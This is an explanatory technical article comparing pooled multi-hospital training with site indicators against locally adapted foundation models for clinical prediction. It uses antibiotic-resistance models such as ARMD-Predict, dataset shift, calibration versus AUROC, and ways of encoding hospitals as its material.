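# Pooled training with hospital identifiers or a locally adapted foundation model: which clinical AI works at a new hospital

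## Two ways to build one clinical model for many hospitals

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death during the stay, readmission within a month, or an infection that resists a given drug. Researchers often develop such a model on one hospital's records, and its predictions tend to be worse at a second hospital.

The two main remedies are a pooled model and a locally adapted foundation model. A pooled model is a single model that analysts train on the combined patient-level records of several hospitals, usually with a site indicator, an input that identifies where each record came from. A site is any hospital or health system that supplies data or uses the model. A foundation model is one that a developer has already trained on a large body of records without any particular prediction task in mind. Each hospital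 then uses its own data to fit that model to its patients, a step known as local adaptation.

### Choosing an antibiotic before the culture result

When a doctor suspects a urinary or bloodstream infection, a laboratory grows bacteria from the patient's sample and tests which antibiotics stop them. Treatment cannot wait for the result, so the doctor often has to choose a drug 24 to 72 hours before it arrives (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026, *ARMD-Predict*). Too narrow a drug may leave a resistant infection untreated, while needlessly broad treatment encourages resistance.

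The usual aid is an antibiogram, a hospital's table of how often each antibiotic has worked against the bacteria found there. Its shortcoming is that it gives averages. *Personalized Antibiogram* aims to fix this with a model trained on bacteria from 127 hospitals of the US Veterans Health Administration. A model can take account of the individual patient's earlier resistant cultures, recent antibiotics, age, ward and other illnesses. If x stands for these inputs, and y is 1 when the infection resists the drug and 0 when it does not, the model estimates P(y=1|x), the probability of resistance given the inputs.

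Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models of this kind only on Stanford's records and tested them at three other health systems. In the worst case they show, for vancomycin in inpatient urine cultures, the AUROC (how well a model ranks patients, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.838 at Stanford to 0.738 at East Carolina University Health.

The two places differ in several ways. The median Stanford patient lived in a neighbourhood at the 3rd national percentile of deprivation, and the median East Carolina patient lived in one at the 80th. Inpatients accounted for 53% of the test results at Stanford and 84% at East Carolina. Stanford inferred 21% of its labels from other laboratory findings instead of testing the drug directly, compared with 7% at East Carolina. Any of these differences might have contributed to the drop, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

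Models that use data from laboratory instruments also have this problem. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* reports AUROC losses of 0.065 to 0.225 when models that take mass spectra of already-grown bacteria as input were trained and tested on data from different sources.

### Kinds of hospital-level shift

A hospital-level shift is a difference between hospitals in patients, outcome rates, measurement, coding or treatment that changes how a model performs. Three quantities help describe it. P(x) is the mix of inputs among a hospital's patients, P(y) is the overall frequency of the outcome, and P(y|x) is the frequency of the outcome among patients with the same inputs.

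- Outcome rate, a change in P(y). Gentamicin worked against 63.9% of *E. coli* samples at one hospital in Fiji and 81.3% at another, according to *Antimicrobial susceptibility trends of WHO critical Gram-negative pathogens in Fijian Hospitals, 2016–2021*.
- Case mix, a change in P(x). Among the US intensive care units in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), one hospital has younger patients than average and another has older ones.
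- What staff measure, and when: a change in P(x) and often in P(y|x). At one emergency department an order for a calcium test predicted admission, as Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction across healthcare settings*, explain, because staff there ordered it as part of a routine set for sicker patients.
- Coding, a change in the meaning of x or y. The definition of sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so two hospitals that apply different versions will label different patients as septic.
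- Treatment practice, usually a change in P(y|x). If one clinic prescribes the dementia drug donepezil only in advanced disease and another prescribes it early, the same prescription signals a different risk of severe dementia.
- The relation between predictors and outcome, a change in P(y|x) by definition. If a resistant strain circulates in the nursing homes around one hospital, nursing-home residence is a stronger warning there than elsewhere.

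The sepsis and donepezil examples come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026). Machine-learning researchers have names for the simplest patterns. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) highlights two possible causes, different standards of care and unrecorded differences between patients. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. For example, resistance may be more common at one hospital, while resistant cases look the same in the records at both.

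Pure cases are uncommon because several things usually change together. The quantities also depend on each other. P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over the hospital's patients, so a hospital with more high-risk patients will have a higher outcome rate even if each patient would have the same risk elsewhere.

A hospital can also have less resistance than others to one drug and more to another, so a model can't correct for resistance with a single adjustment per hospital. In the three Korean hospitals of *Carbapenem Resistance and ESBL-Producing Enterobacteriaceae in Patients with Urological Infections*, the one with the least ciprofloxacin resistance in *E. coli* in 2021 (54.8%) had the most cefotaxime resistance (44.7%).

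Knowing which distribution has changed is often not enough to choose a remedy. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution. They try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's patients, but it barely helps. The model fails because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would produce different numbers for the same patient, so the measurements need to be corrected.

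### Transportability

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) develops a formal account of when a finding from one population supports a conclusion about another. Its main example is applying the result of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average.

Some made-up numbers show the idea. Suppose the treatment helps 2 in 100 younger people and 10 in 100 older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are older, the average benefit there is 4.4 in 100. If half of New Yorkers are older, the benefit in New York should be 6 in 100, and nobody has to run a second trial to find that out. In symbols, with t for the treatment, z for the age group and a star for New York:

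P\*(y|do(t)) = Σ P(y|do(t), z) · P\*(z), summed over the age groups z.

Here do(t) means the experimenters set the treatment themselves. The first term on the right comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's population figures.

The sum is right only if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, and the calculation can't guarantee that. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily it can go wrong by replacing age with language skill, which is correlated with age but has no effect on the outcome. If the cities differ in language skill because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If New Yorkers are the same ages but learn the language earlier, the result carries over unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. When nobody has measured age, the data can look identical in both cases.

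For this reason they start from a causal diagram, with an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. A causal effect is transportable if the diagram, the original study and observations of the new population are enough to compute a unique value for it in the new population. Leaving out one of these arrows means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations, and somebody has to defend that assumption on medical grounds.

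Their theory is mainly about treatment effects, though they note that it can also help carry statistical findings from one observational study to another. They add that pooling data from two populations gives a more precise estimate of whatever the populations have in common. That is much of the case for a pooled model, but the gain is limited to what the populations share.

For prediction models, transportability has a more practical meaning and is a matter of degree. It is how well a model's predictions hold at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, with the amount of local adaptation stated. The amount of adaptation matters because a model that works after a hospital has refitted it on thousands of its own patients has passed a much easier test than one that works without refitting.

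### AUROC and calibration

Whether predictions "hold" depends on the measure used. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with resistant infections have predicted risks of 40% and 20%, and three patients without resistance have 30%, 10% and 5%. There are six ways to pair a patient with resistance and a patient without it. The model orders every pair correctly except 20% against 30%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

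Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have resistant infections. Expected calibration error (ECE) is one measure of the mismatch. It is the average gap between predicted risk and observed rate across bins of patients with similar predicted risks, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. If one bin has 300 patients with an average prediction of 10% and an observed rate of 15%, and the other has 100 patients with an average prediction of 40% and an observed rate of 60%, the ECE is (300 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.20) / 400, or about 0.09.

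Halving every prediction would ruin a good model's calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. AUROC can also change while calibration stays good. For example, a model might have only one input, whether the patient has had a resistant culture before. Analysts fit it at hospital A, where the risk of resistance is 50% for patients with such a history and 10% for the rest. Hospitals B and C then use it unchanged.

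| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an earlier resistant culture | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Overall resistance rate | 30% | 46% | 10% |
| True risk with an earlier resistant culture (model: 50%) | 50% | 50% | 21% |
| True risk without one (model: 10%) | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Hospital B is a referral centre where nearly everyone has a history of resistance. Only P(x) differs from hospital A, so the predicted risks are still correct, but the patients are so alike that the model can hardly distinguish between them, and the AUROC drops to 0.57. At hospital C, resistance is rarer than at A, but resistant cases have the same mix of histories as at A, and so do non-resistant cases. The model ranks patients as well as it did at A, but its predicted risks are far too high. A doctor at C who prescribes a broader drug whenever the predicted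 risk exceeds 30% will do so for four patients in ten, although their true risk is 21%.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, connects these two patterns to cause and effect. A prognostic model often predicts from causes, such as a heart attack in the next ten years from age and diabetes. Moving it to a different kind of clinic changes the distribution of the causes, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated and its AUROC moves, as at hospital B. A diagnostic model often works backwards from effects, such as a present disease from its symptoms. Here the move changes how common the disease is, and the result looks like hospital C.

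He tested part of this theory on a registry of cardiovascular models. Changes in AUROC between the original study and later validations varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models. The registry also had no calibration figures, so he could not use it to test the other half of the theory.

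The antibiotic task probably belongs to neither group. An earlier resistant culture and the present resistance probably both reflect bacteria that the patient has been carrying, and neither causes the other. In van Amsterdam's scheme, this is prediction from a common cause, where P(y|x) and P(x|y) can both differ between hospitals, so a hospital should be ready for both measures to change.

### What each approach trains, and on whose data

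To build a pooled model, the hospitals first put their records into a common format, so that a given drug, test or diagnosis occupies the same column everywhere. Analysts then combine all the patients in one table, add the site indicator (typically one yes/no column per hospital) and fit a single model to the known outcomes. In a logistic regression the result has the form

log-odds of resistance = a + b·x + c(s),

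where b is the same for all hospitals and c(s) is an offset for hospital s. Decision-tree methods are more flexible and can give a predictor more weight at one hospital than at another.

Pooled training uses patient records and labels (the recorded outcomes) from every hospital in the pool, and the records have to leave the hospitals for a central database. Barak-Corren and colleagues consider this transfer a significant privacy risk. Federated learning avoids it by keeping the records in place while the hospitals train jointly by exchanging model parameters or updates.

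To use the finished model, a new hospital must supply the same inputs in the same format, but it doesn't need to supply outcomes. The model has no c(s) for the new hospital because the training data included none of the hospital's patients.

The other approach is to adapt a foundation model to each hospital. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 84 foundation models for medical records. Fifty of them were language models for clinical or biomedical text. The other 34 take a patient's medical history as a sequence of events, mostly coded diagnoses, drugs and tests. These 34 are the closest alternatives to a pooled model because they use much the same data.

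The developer pretrains such a model on a large collection of records with a training goal that needs no outcome labels, for example predicting the next event in a patient's history. The trained model turns any history into a patient representation, a fixed-length list of numbers that condenses it. A hospital then runs its own past patients through the model, matches the representations with what happened to those patients, and fits a task head, a small model that turns the representation into a prediction. If g(x) is the representation, a logistic-regression head has the form

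log-odds of resistance = a(s) + w(s)·g(x).

Here all hospitals share g, and each hospital has its own a(s) and w(s). A hospital can also adapt g itself. Continued pretraining trains g further on the hospital's unlabelled records before the hospital fits a head, and full fine-tuning uses labelled outcomes to adjust all the weights.

So the new hospital has to supply more than it would for a pooled model: records in the codes that the foundation model accepts, people and computers to fit the model, and outcomes for each task. The hope is that fitting will take far fewer outcomes than training a model from scratch, because the foundation model has already learned general patterns in medical histories during pretraining. In 2023 Wornow and colleagues found that a significant number of the event-sequence models had been shown to need fewer outcomes, but they found little evidence that foundation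 models made deployment simpler or cheaper. Few developers had released the weights of these models, so most hospitals could not have tried them.

The two designs can be combined. A developer can pretrain a foundation model on pooled records, and a hospital can recalibrate a pooled model with its own outcomes. In their basic forms, the designs differ in where the task labels come from. A pooled model's labels come mostly from other hospitals, while an adapted foundation model's labels come from the hospital where it will be used.

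### Four situations a hospital can be in

How much either approach can do depends on what the hospital has to offer.

| Situation | Pooled model | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital was in the training pool | Runs with the hospital's own site indicator | Runs with a task head fitted partly or wholly on the hospital's outcomes |
| New hospital, no usable data | Runs as it is, with no valid site indicator | Runs only with a task head from elsewhere |
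| New hospital, unlabelled records | Analysts can reweight the training patients to resemble the new ones | Continued pretraining is possible; the task head still comes from elsewhere |
| New hospital, labelled outcomes | Recalibration or refitting | A local task head, or retraining of all the weights |

Authors use the word "generalises" for success in all four, and it means something different each time.

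For a hospital in the training pool, a model works if it performs well on that hospital's patients who were not in the training data. The right test uses patients held back from training, preferably those from a later period. A good result is useful to that hospital but is little evidence of how the model would perform at others.

For a new hospital with no usable past records, a model generalises if its predictions are right from the first day. The hospital still has to enter each patient's details. Researchers usually check this with a leave-one-hospital-out test, in which they train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Predicting without local records is the hardest of the four demands, and the only one that tests a model's transportability without any adaptation.

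A new hospital can use unlabelled records to estimate P(x) and see how its patients differ from the training patients, but it cannot use them to estimate P(y|x). In this setting, a model generalises if adjusting it using inputs alone improves its predictions, but the hospital cannot check this itself. Many hospitals also have an antibiogram, which gives the local resistance rate, P(y), even if nobody has linked outcomes to individual patients. That rate is almost enough to correct a shift like the one at hospital C.

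With labelled outcomes, a hospital can measure AUROC and calibration directly and adapt whichever model it likes. It can also forgo both approaches and train a local model from scratch on its own data, which Barak-Corren and colleagues recommend as the benchmark. A shared model is worth using here only if it beats the local model or matches it with fewer labelled patients. Results should therefore include the number of labelled patients, because an advantage with 100 may disappear by 10,000.

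## Training a pooled model with a hospital indicator

Most of the work on a pooled model comes before training. Analysts map each hospital's records to common definitions, decide how to handle variables that some hospitals lack, and choose the features (the model's inputs). They then choose a way to represent the site, and fit the model. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, who found that Stanford's antibiotic models did worse elsewhere, followed these steps to build ARMD-Predict, a set of pooled models for four US health systems: Stanford, East Carolina, UT Southwestern in Dallas and Mass General Brigham in Boston.

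### Mapping records to common definitions

Hospitals use different names for the same drug, so the ARMD-Predict team drew up a list of aliases by hand. For example, the list matches "pip/tazo" at one hospital to "piperacillin-tazobactam" at another. The team warns that mistakes in such a list can split one drug's data or merge the data of two. Laboratories report each antibiotic test result as susceptible, intermediate or resistant, and the team counted intermediate results as resistant because a standard dose may not work in these cases.

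Columns with the same name can still differ in content. At Stanford, the team's first method for finding earlier prescriptions picked out only those dated the same day as the culture, so patients appeared to have received an antibiotic on the day of 53.8% of the cultures. Without a time, the team could not tell whether a patient took the drug before the culture or because of the infection that prompted it. After the team removed same-day records at all four sites, the median time since the last antibiotic rose from 0 to 70 days.

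For intensive care, software can do part of the mapping. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) used the R package ricu to extract 52 inputs, with common names and units, from several databases. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) avoids mapping codes by writing each medical event as text and passing it through an encoder that all the hospitals share. This saves a lot of manual work, but two hospitals can still use the same words for different things.

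Some variables can't be mapped well enough across databases to be used. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, had to leave out mechanical ventilation because one of the databases had no comparable definition of when an episode began and ended. The study also had to leave out the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness, because the databases coded it differently.

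### Variables that some hospitals lack

The ARMD-Predict team kept only the 610 of 677 columns that all four sites could supply. UT Southwestern's data had no vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, so none of the released models uses them, even though the other three sites recorded them.

The alternative is to keep the column and leave it blank where a hospital has no data. XGBoost, the decision-tree method behind ARMD-Predict, accepts blanks and learns which branch to send them down. But a column that is always blank at one hospital acts as a hidden site indicator. Filling the blanks with an average value has the same effect, because every patient there gets the same number.

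Hospitals still differ when a model uses only the variables they share. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a blood-pressure model that did badly on eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at many US hospitals. Restricting the model to the 16 variables available everywhere made its external results worse. The restricted model's R² was −0.115, which means predicting the average blood pressure for everyone would have been more accurate.

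Blanks within a shared column also need a rule. A patient who has never had a resistant infection has no "days since the last one", and a zero would mean that it happened today. ARMD-Predict uses 99,999 days instead. This fits its rule that the predicted chance of a drug working must not fall as the time since the last resistant infection increases.

### Features that record what staff measured

Hospital records show test results as well as which tests staff ordered and how often. Doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, so these patterns help predict outcomes. The patterns also depend on local habits, as with the calcium test that predicted admission at one emergency department.

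Pike tested how well such features transfer between hospitals when predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One set of models used the latest measurements and summaries of their course. Another set also used features for the timing and frequency of measurements. Pike trained both sets on 7,762 patients from MIMIC, a database from a single Boston hospital, and compared their log loss, a measure of error that penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily.

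Among later patients at the same hospital, the observation patterns reduced log loss by 0.0056 and raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876. Among 43,878 patients at 204 eICU hospitals, they gave no clear benefit. Log loss was 0.0011 higher (95% confidence interval −0.0009 to 0.0036). When each hospital counted equally, the patterns made predictions slightly but detectably worse.

By contrast, in models trained on eICU's many hospitals, the observation patterns reduced log loss by 0.0040 at eICU hospitals left out of training. They also helped when Pike applied the models to the Boston patients, even after Pike cut the training sample to 7,762 patients. Training the Boston models on more Boston patients produced no clear benefit at eICU. Pike concludes that variety in the training data's measurement practices may matter more than the number of patients. This favors pooling, although the databases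 also differ in their patients and definitions, and Pike could not separate these effects.

Earlier work on vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, found that measurement habits can differ widely between hospitals. Staff measured lactate in the first day of 66% of intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, compared with 11% at Methodist Le Bonheur Healthcare in Memphis. Models trained in Boston to predict the start of vasopressor treatment, using only indicators of what staff had recently measured, often did no better than chance in Memphis.

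But the indicators were useful during training. Logistic regressions fitted in Boston usually transferred best to Memphis when researchers trained them on both physiological values and measurement indicators, then ignored the indicators when making predictions. The Boston model trained without indicators had learned an implausible relation between blood pressure and risk. With the indicators in training, low blood pressure raised the predicted risk, as it should. The benefit was less clear for models trained in Memphis.

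Observation-pattern features are therefore better suited to a pool of many varied hospitals than to a pool of two or three, but they still make a model fragile. When Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements, the eICU-trained models with these features did worse than those without them. Leaving the features out removes only part of the information, since XGBoost can still use the fact that a laboratory value is blank.

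### Ways to encode the site

*Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 cardiovascular prediction models built on data from several centres. For 39 of them, the analysis did not account for which centre each patient came from.

The simplest encoding, one yes/no column per hospital, is also known as one-hot encoding. In a logistic regression it produces the hospital offsets of the earlier formula, which statisticians call fixed intercepts. In shorter notation:

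logit p = f(x) + a_s.

Here logit p is the log-odds, f(x) is the part that all hospitals share, and a_s is the offset for hospital s. Fixed intercepts are unreliable for small hospitals. For example, if a hospital has 15 patients and none had the outcome, the best-fitting offset is minus infinity, and the model predicts zero risk for everyone there.

Random intercepts avoid this by treating the offsets as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The model estimates its variance from the data and pulls the offsets of small hospitals towards the average. *Prediction models for clustered data* (Bouwmeester, Twisk and colleagues, 2013) used this method to predict nausea and vomiting in 1,642 surgical patients. The patients were grouped by anaesthetist instead of hospital, with between 1 and 460 patients for each of the 19 anaesthetists, and the estimated variance was 0.15. By a standard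 approximation, the model would keep about 94% of the raw difference from the average for an anaesthetist with 460 patients, and about 41% for one with 20.

A learned embedding represents each hospital as a short list of numbers that a neural network adjusts during training. *Transfer Learning with Distance Covariance for Random Forest* (2025) uses an embedding for the admission diagnosis, with eight numbers for each category. The same technique would replace 200 hospital columns with eight, but with only four hospitals it would not reduce the number of columns. Hospitals with similar patterns could end up with similar numbers.

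Hospital-specific output layers let a pooled model vary the most between hospitals. The hospitals share most of a neural network, but each has its own final layer. A foundation model with local task heads has a similar structure, but here the developer trains the shared part and all the output layers together, on labelled outcomes from every hospital.

| Encoding | What the model learns for each hospital | Can it change the ranking within a hospital? | Suits |
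|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intercepts (one column per hospital in a logistic regression) | One offset | Only by changing f | A few large hospitals |
| Random intercepts | One offset, pulled towards the average | Only by changing f | Many hospitals, some of them small |
| One column per hospital in decision trees | Any split that uses the column | Yes | A few large hospitals |
| Learned embedding in a neural network | A short list of numbers | Yes, if the network combines it with x | Hundreds of hospitals |
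| Hospital-specific output layers | A full set of final weights | Yes | Hospitals with many recorded outcomes |

Analysts can also give the model a hospital's characteristics instead of its identity. Wynants and colleagues suggest inputs such as whether a centre is a specialist referral hospital. Unlike a hospital identifier, such an input has a valid value at a hospital outside the training pool.

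### When the site adds information

A site indicator can improve predictions only if the outcome y still depends on the site s among patients with the same features x, meaning that P(y|x, s) differs from P(y|x). If the two are equal, analysts can ignore the site even when patients differ greatly between hospitals. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) explains this for extra variables in general.

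A hospital indicator would add nothing to a model trained on pooled data from the invented hospitals A and B in the earlier table, because patients with the same history have the same risk at both. It would help a great deal if the pool were A and C, where patients with the same history have different risks.

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) proves that this dependence is a necessary condition for a model to gain from information about where a patient's data came from. The paper proposes a practical check: train one model with the site and one without it, then compare their errors. It also warns that the check can mislead. If the risk of an outcome rises steeply after age 80 but the analysts fit a straight line for age, a hospital with many very old patients will get a positive offset that compensates for the poor fit. The indicator then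 seems to help, although patients of the same age have the same risk at every hospital. The check may also miss a real difference between hospitals if the model has too little data to learn it.

Even a real difference doesn't show why the hospitals differ. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) gives a stylised example with a lactate-based warning flag for sepsis. At one hospital 79% of flagged patients truly have sepsis, compared with 95% at the other, so flagged patients at the second hospital are more likely to die. A pooled model with a site indicator would correctly predict this higher risk. The flag may simply mean something different at each hospital, with the hospital having no effect on a patient with sepsis. Or moving a patient with sepsis from the first hospital to the second may raise the risk of death by 9.6 percentage points. The records fit both explanations equally well.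 This ambiguity may not matter for prediction, but it makes the offset an unreliable measure of a hospital's quality.

### What an offset does to the ranking

Two patients at the same hospital have the same offset a_s, so it cancels out of the difference between their log-odds, which is f(x₁) − f(x₂). Adding the offset to a finished model therefore raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk at that hospital without changing their order.

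However, fitting the offsets together with f can change f. In the data of Bouwmeester and colleagues, some anaesthetists used inhaled anaesthetics much more often than others. In a standard regression, these drugs had a coefficient of −0.03, which is practically no effect on nausea. With an offset for each anaesthetist, the coefficient became 0.19. The patients of anaesthetists who often used these drugs probably had less nausea for other reasons, which lowered the drugs' coefficient in the standard regression. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero, and the change did not improve the ranking of each anaesthetist's own patients.

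Interactions, which give a predictor a different weight at each hospital, can directly change how patients rank. Suppose living in a nursing home adds 1.5 to the log-odds of resistance at one hospital and 0.3 at another, while an earlier resistant culture adds 1.0 at both. At the first hospital, a nursing-home resident with no earlier resistant culture should rank above a patient who lives at home and has had one, but at the second hospital the resident should rank below that patient. Offsets alone cannot produce both orders. Decision trees, embeddings and separate output layers can, if the data contain enough outcomes to learn the difference. Wynants and colleagues note that such interactions may be rare and have little influence on predictions.

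### Pooled and within-hospital AUROC

A hospital indicator can still raise the pooled AUROC. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, with outcome rates of 10% and 30%, and the other predictors are noise. A model that uses only the hospital indicator assigns a 10% risk to every patient at the first hospital and a 30% risk to every patient at the second.

Of the 400 patients with the outcome, 300 (75%) are at the second hospital. Of the 1,600 without it, 900 (56.25%) are at the first. In a random pair of one patient with the outcome and one without, the model ranks the two correctly when the patient with the outcome is at the second hospital and the other is at the first. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.5625, or 0.422. In another 0.469 of pairs both patients are at the same hospital and have the same predicted risk, and each such tie counts as half. So the pooled AUROC is

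0.422 + 0.469/2 = 0.66.

Within each hospital, the model gives every patient the same prediction, so the AUROC is 0.50. The model therefore can't help a doctor decide which of today's patients needs a broader antibiotic.

The same effect occurs in published comparisons. Wynants and colleagues simulated 500 centres with different outcome rates and a single predictor. Adding centre offsets raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.79. Both models ranked patients within a centre by that predictor, so the whole gain came from pairs of patients at different centres. In Bouwmeester and colleagues' study of surgical patients, offsets raised the overall AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69, but the average AUROC among patients of the same anaesthetist was 0.63 without offsets and 0.62 with them.

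van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, therefore recommend calculating the figure within each centre and then averaging, at least for models that support decisions inside a centre. The choice of average matters. For their model of death after brain injury, tested at 35 European centres, equal weights gave 0.75. Weighting each centre by the precision of its own estimate gave 0.84, because a few centres dominated. They prefer a random-effects average, which allows for true differences between centres. It came to 0.77, and they predicted that the value at a further centre would lie between 0.60 and 0.95. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) averages over its patient cohorts in this way, precisely so that a model gets no credit for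 separating cohorts with different response rates.

Offsets can still correct calibration. In the two-hospital example, a model without the indicator would predict 20% for everyone, which is twice the true rate at one hospital and too low at the other. With the indicator, the average predicted risk is right at each hospital. When a decision depends on a risk threshold, this correction can matter more than a small change in AUROC. Wynants and colleagues argue that calibration within centres may matter most, since that is where doctors interpret and act on predictions.

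### Redundant indicators and shortcuts

If the other inputs already reveal the hospital, an indicator is redundant. Müller and colleagues give the example of a medical scan whose outer edge shows which brand of scanner produced it. A model that receives the whole image can infer the brand without an indicator.

Analysts can check whether a hospital indicator is redundant by training a classifier to predict the hospital from the other inputs. If the classifier is nearly always right, the indicator will add little to a flexible model. It may still help a plain logistic regression, which is limited in how it can combine scattered clues to identify the hospital. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a classifier using chest X-rays could distinguish two sites almost perfectly.

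ARMD-Predict's inputs contain strong clues to which hospital a patient came from. For example, the neighbourhood deprivation score differs widely between Stanford and East Carolina. At Mass General Brigham, it is an average for a postal area instead of a national percentile, and it is missing for 45% of patients, compared with 5% at East Carolina. A pooled model therefore still receives information about the site after the hospital indicator is removed.

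An indicator can also become a shortcut, an input that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that won't hold in practice. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) describes a dataset in which positive cases come mostly from one source and negative cases mostly from another. If the compilers number the patients source by source, a model can learn to associate low ID numbers with disease. A site indicator would make this shortcut even easier to learn.

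Suppose one hospital contributes all its cultures to the pool and another contributes only those it sent to a specialist laboratory because it suspected resistance. A model with a hospital indicator would learn that resistance is very common at the second hospital and would overestimate the risk for ordinary patients there. A test set drawn at random from the same pool would also overrepresent resistance at that hospital, so the model's results would look good. To catch this, analysts need to compare each hospital's outcome rate in the pool with the rate among all the patients for whom doctors would use the model.

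Differences in labelling can have a similar effect. ARMD-Predict's sites had unequal shares of inferred labels, and two of the files with these labels had reached the spreadsheet row limit, so an unknown number of labels is missing. A site indicator could absorb these artefacts along with real differences in resistance.

Some methods use the site during training without making it an input. Anchor regression penalizes prediction errors more heavily when the site can explain them, which pushes the model towards relations that hold across sites. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a day ahead, using the source dataset as the site. A decision-tree version reduced squared error by about 1% on four new datasets and about 3% on one from a children's hospital.

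Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) trains a model to minimise the highest average error at any hospital. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so large hospitals have the most influence. In practice, GroupDRO keeps giving more weight to whichever hospital the model currently serves worst. The extra weight won't help if a hospital has high errors because its outcomes are hard to predict.

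### ARMD-Predict with and without the indicator

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues started with 7.5 million observations from 241,227 patients. Each observation is the result for one antibiotic against one organism from one culture. They trained a separate XGBoost model for each combination of antibiotic, sample type and care setting, and reported 23 pooled models in detail. They randomly assigned 60% of patients to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, keeping all of a patient's cultures in the same group.

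The team compared training on Stanford data alone, pooling without a site indicator, pooling with an indicator column for each hospital, and GroupDRO. For inpatient urine cultures, pooling with the indicator gave a median AUROC of 0.765 across 28 combinations of seven antibiotics and four hospitals. Results without the indicator were nearly identical (median difference below 0.001). GroupDRO did no better than ordinary pooling, and at Mass General Brigham its median AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.720 for pooling. The team left the site indicator out of the models it released.

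The indicator probably made so little difference for several reasons. The team calculated these AUROCs within each hospital, where an offset for the hospital cannot change the ranking unless it also changes the rest of the model. XGBoost could have learned interactions between the hospital and other inputs, so the result suggests that few useful ones remained. But the model may also have inferred the hospital from inputs such as the deprivation score. Resistance rates were also often similar. In a later test, the rate was within 3 percentage points of the training rate for 15 of the 20 combinations of model and hospital.

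The comparison is much weaker evidence about calibration, because the reported difference is in AUROC. The team fitted one calibration curve per model for all four hospitals together, though its web application can optionally adjust for the local resistance rate. A hospital with unusually high or low resistance might still benefit from its own offset, even if the ranking stayed the same.

All four hospitals in the main comparison are US academic systems that had supplied training data, so the figure of 0.765 is for new patients at those same hospitals. The test patients also came from the same years as the training patients. When the team instead trained on earlier cultures and tested on later ones, the AUROC fell by an average of about 0.04 across 21 matched analyses, which is far larger than any difference between the pooled strategies.

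The results also don't show how much pooling improved performance over training at Stanford alone. The team tested the Stanford models on every eligible culture at the other hospitals, but tested the pooled models only on cultures from the fifth of patients held back for testing. At Mass General Brigham, the median was 18,869 cultures for the Stanford models and 3,729 for the pooled models. The patients were different, and the team says the comparison can't be used to estimate the gain.

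## Using the pooled model at a hospital it has never seen

A pooled model with a site indicator has an offset a_s for each hospital in its training data. A new hospital has no offset, so somebody has to choose one. The released ARMD-Predict models avoid this choice by leaving the indicator out. But if similar patients have different risks at different hospitals, a model that ignores the hospital will be wrong at some of them.

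### Substitutes for the missing indicator

| Choice | What the new hospital supplies | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All hospital columns set to zero | Nothing | Depends on the coding; often that it matches one particular known hospital |
| Average of the predictions for the known hospitals | Nothing | It resembles a random pick from the known hospitals |
| Random intercept set to its mean | Nothing | It is an average hospital |
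| Integration over the distribution of intercepts | Nothing | Its intercept comes from the same distribution as the others |
| Offset of the most similar hospital | Outcome rate or patient characteristics | Hospitals that match on these have the same offset |
| Hospital descriptors as inputs | The descriptors | They relate to risk as they did at the known hospitals |
| Adjustment to the local outcome rate | Outcome rate | Only the frequency of the outcome differs |
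| Intercept fitted to local data | Patients with recorded outcomes | The predictors have the same effects as elsewhere |

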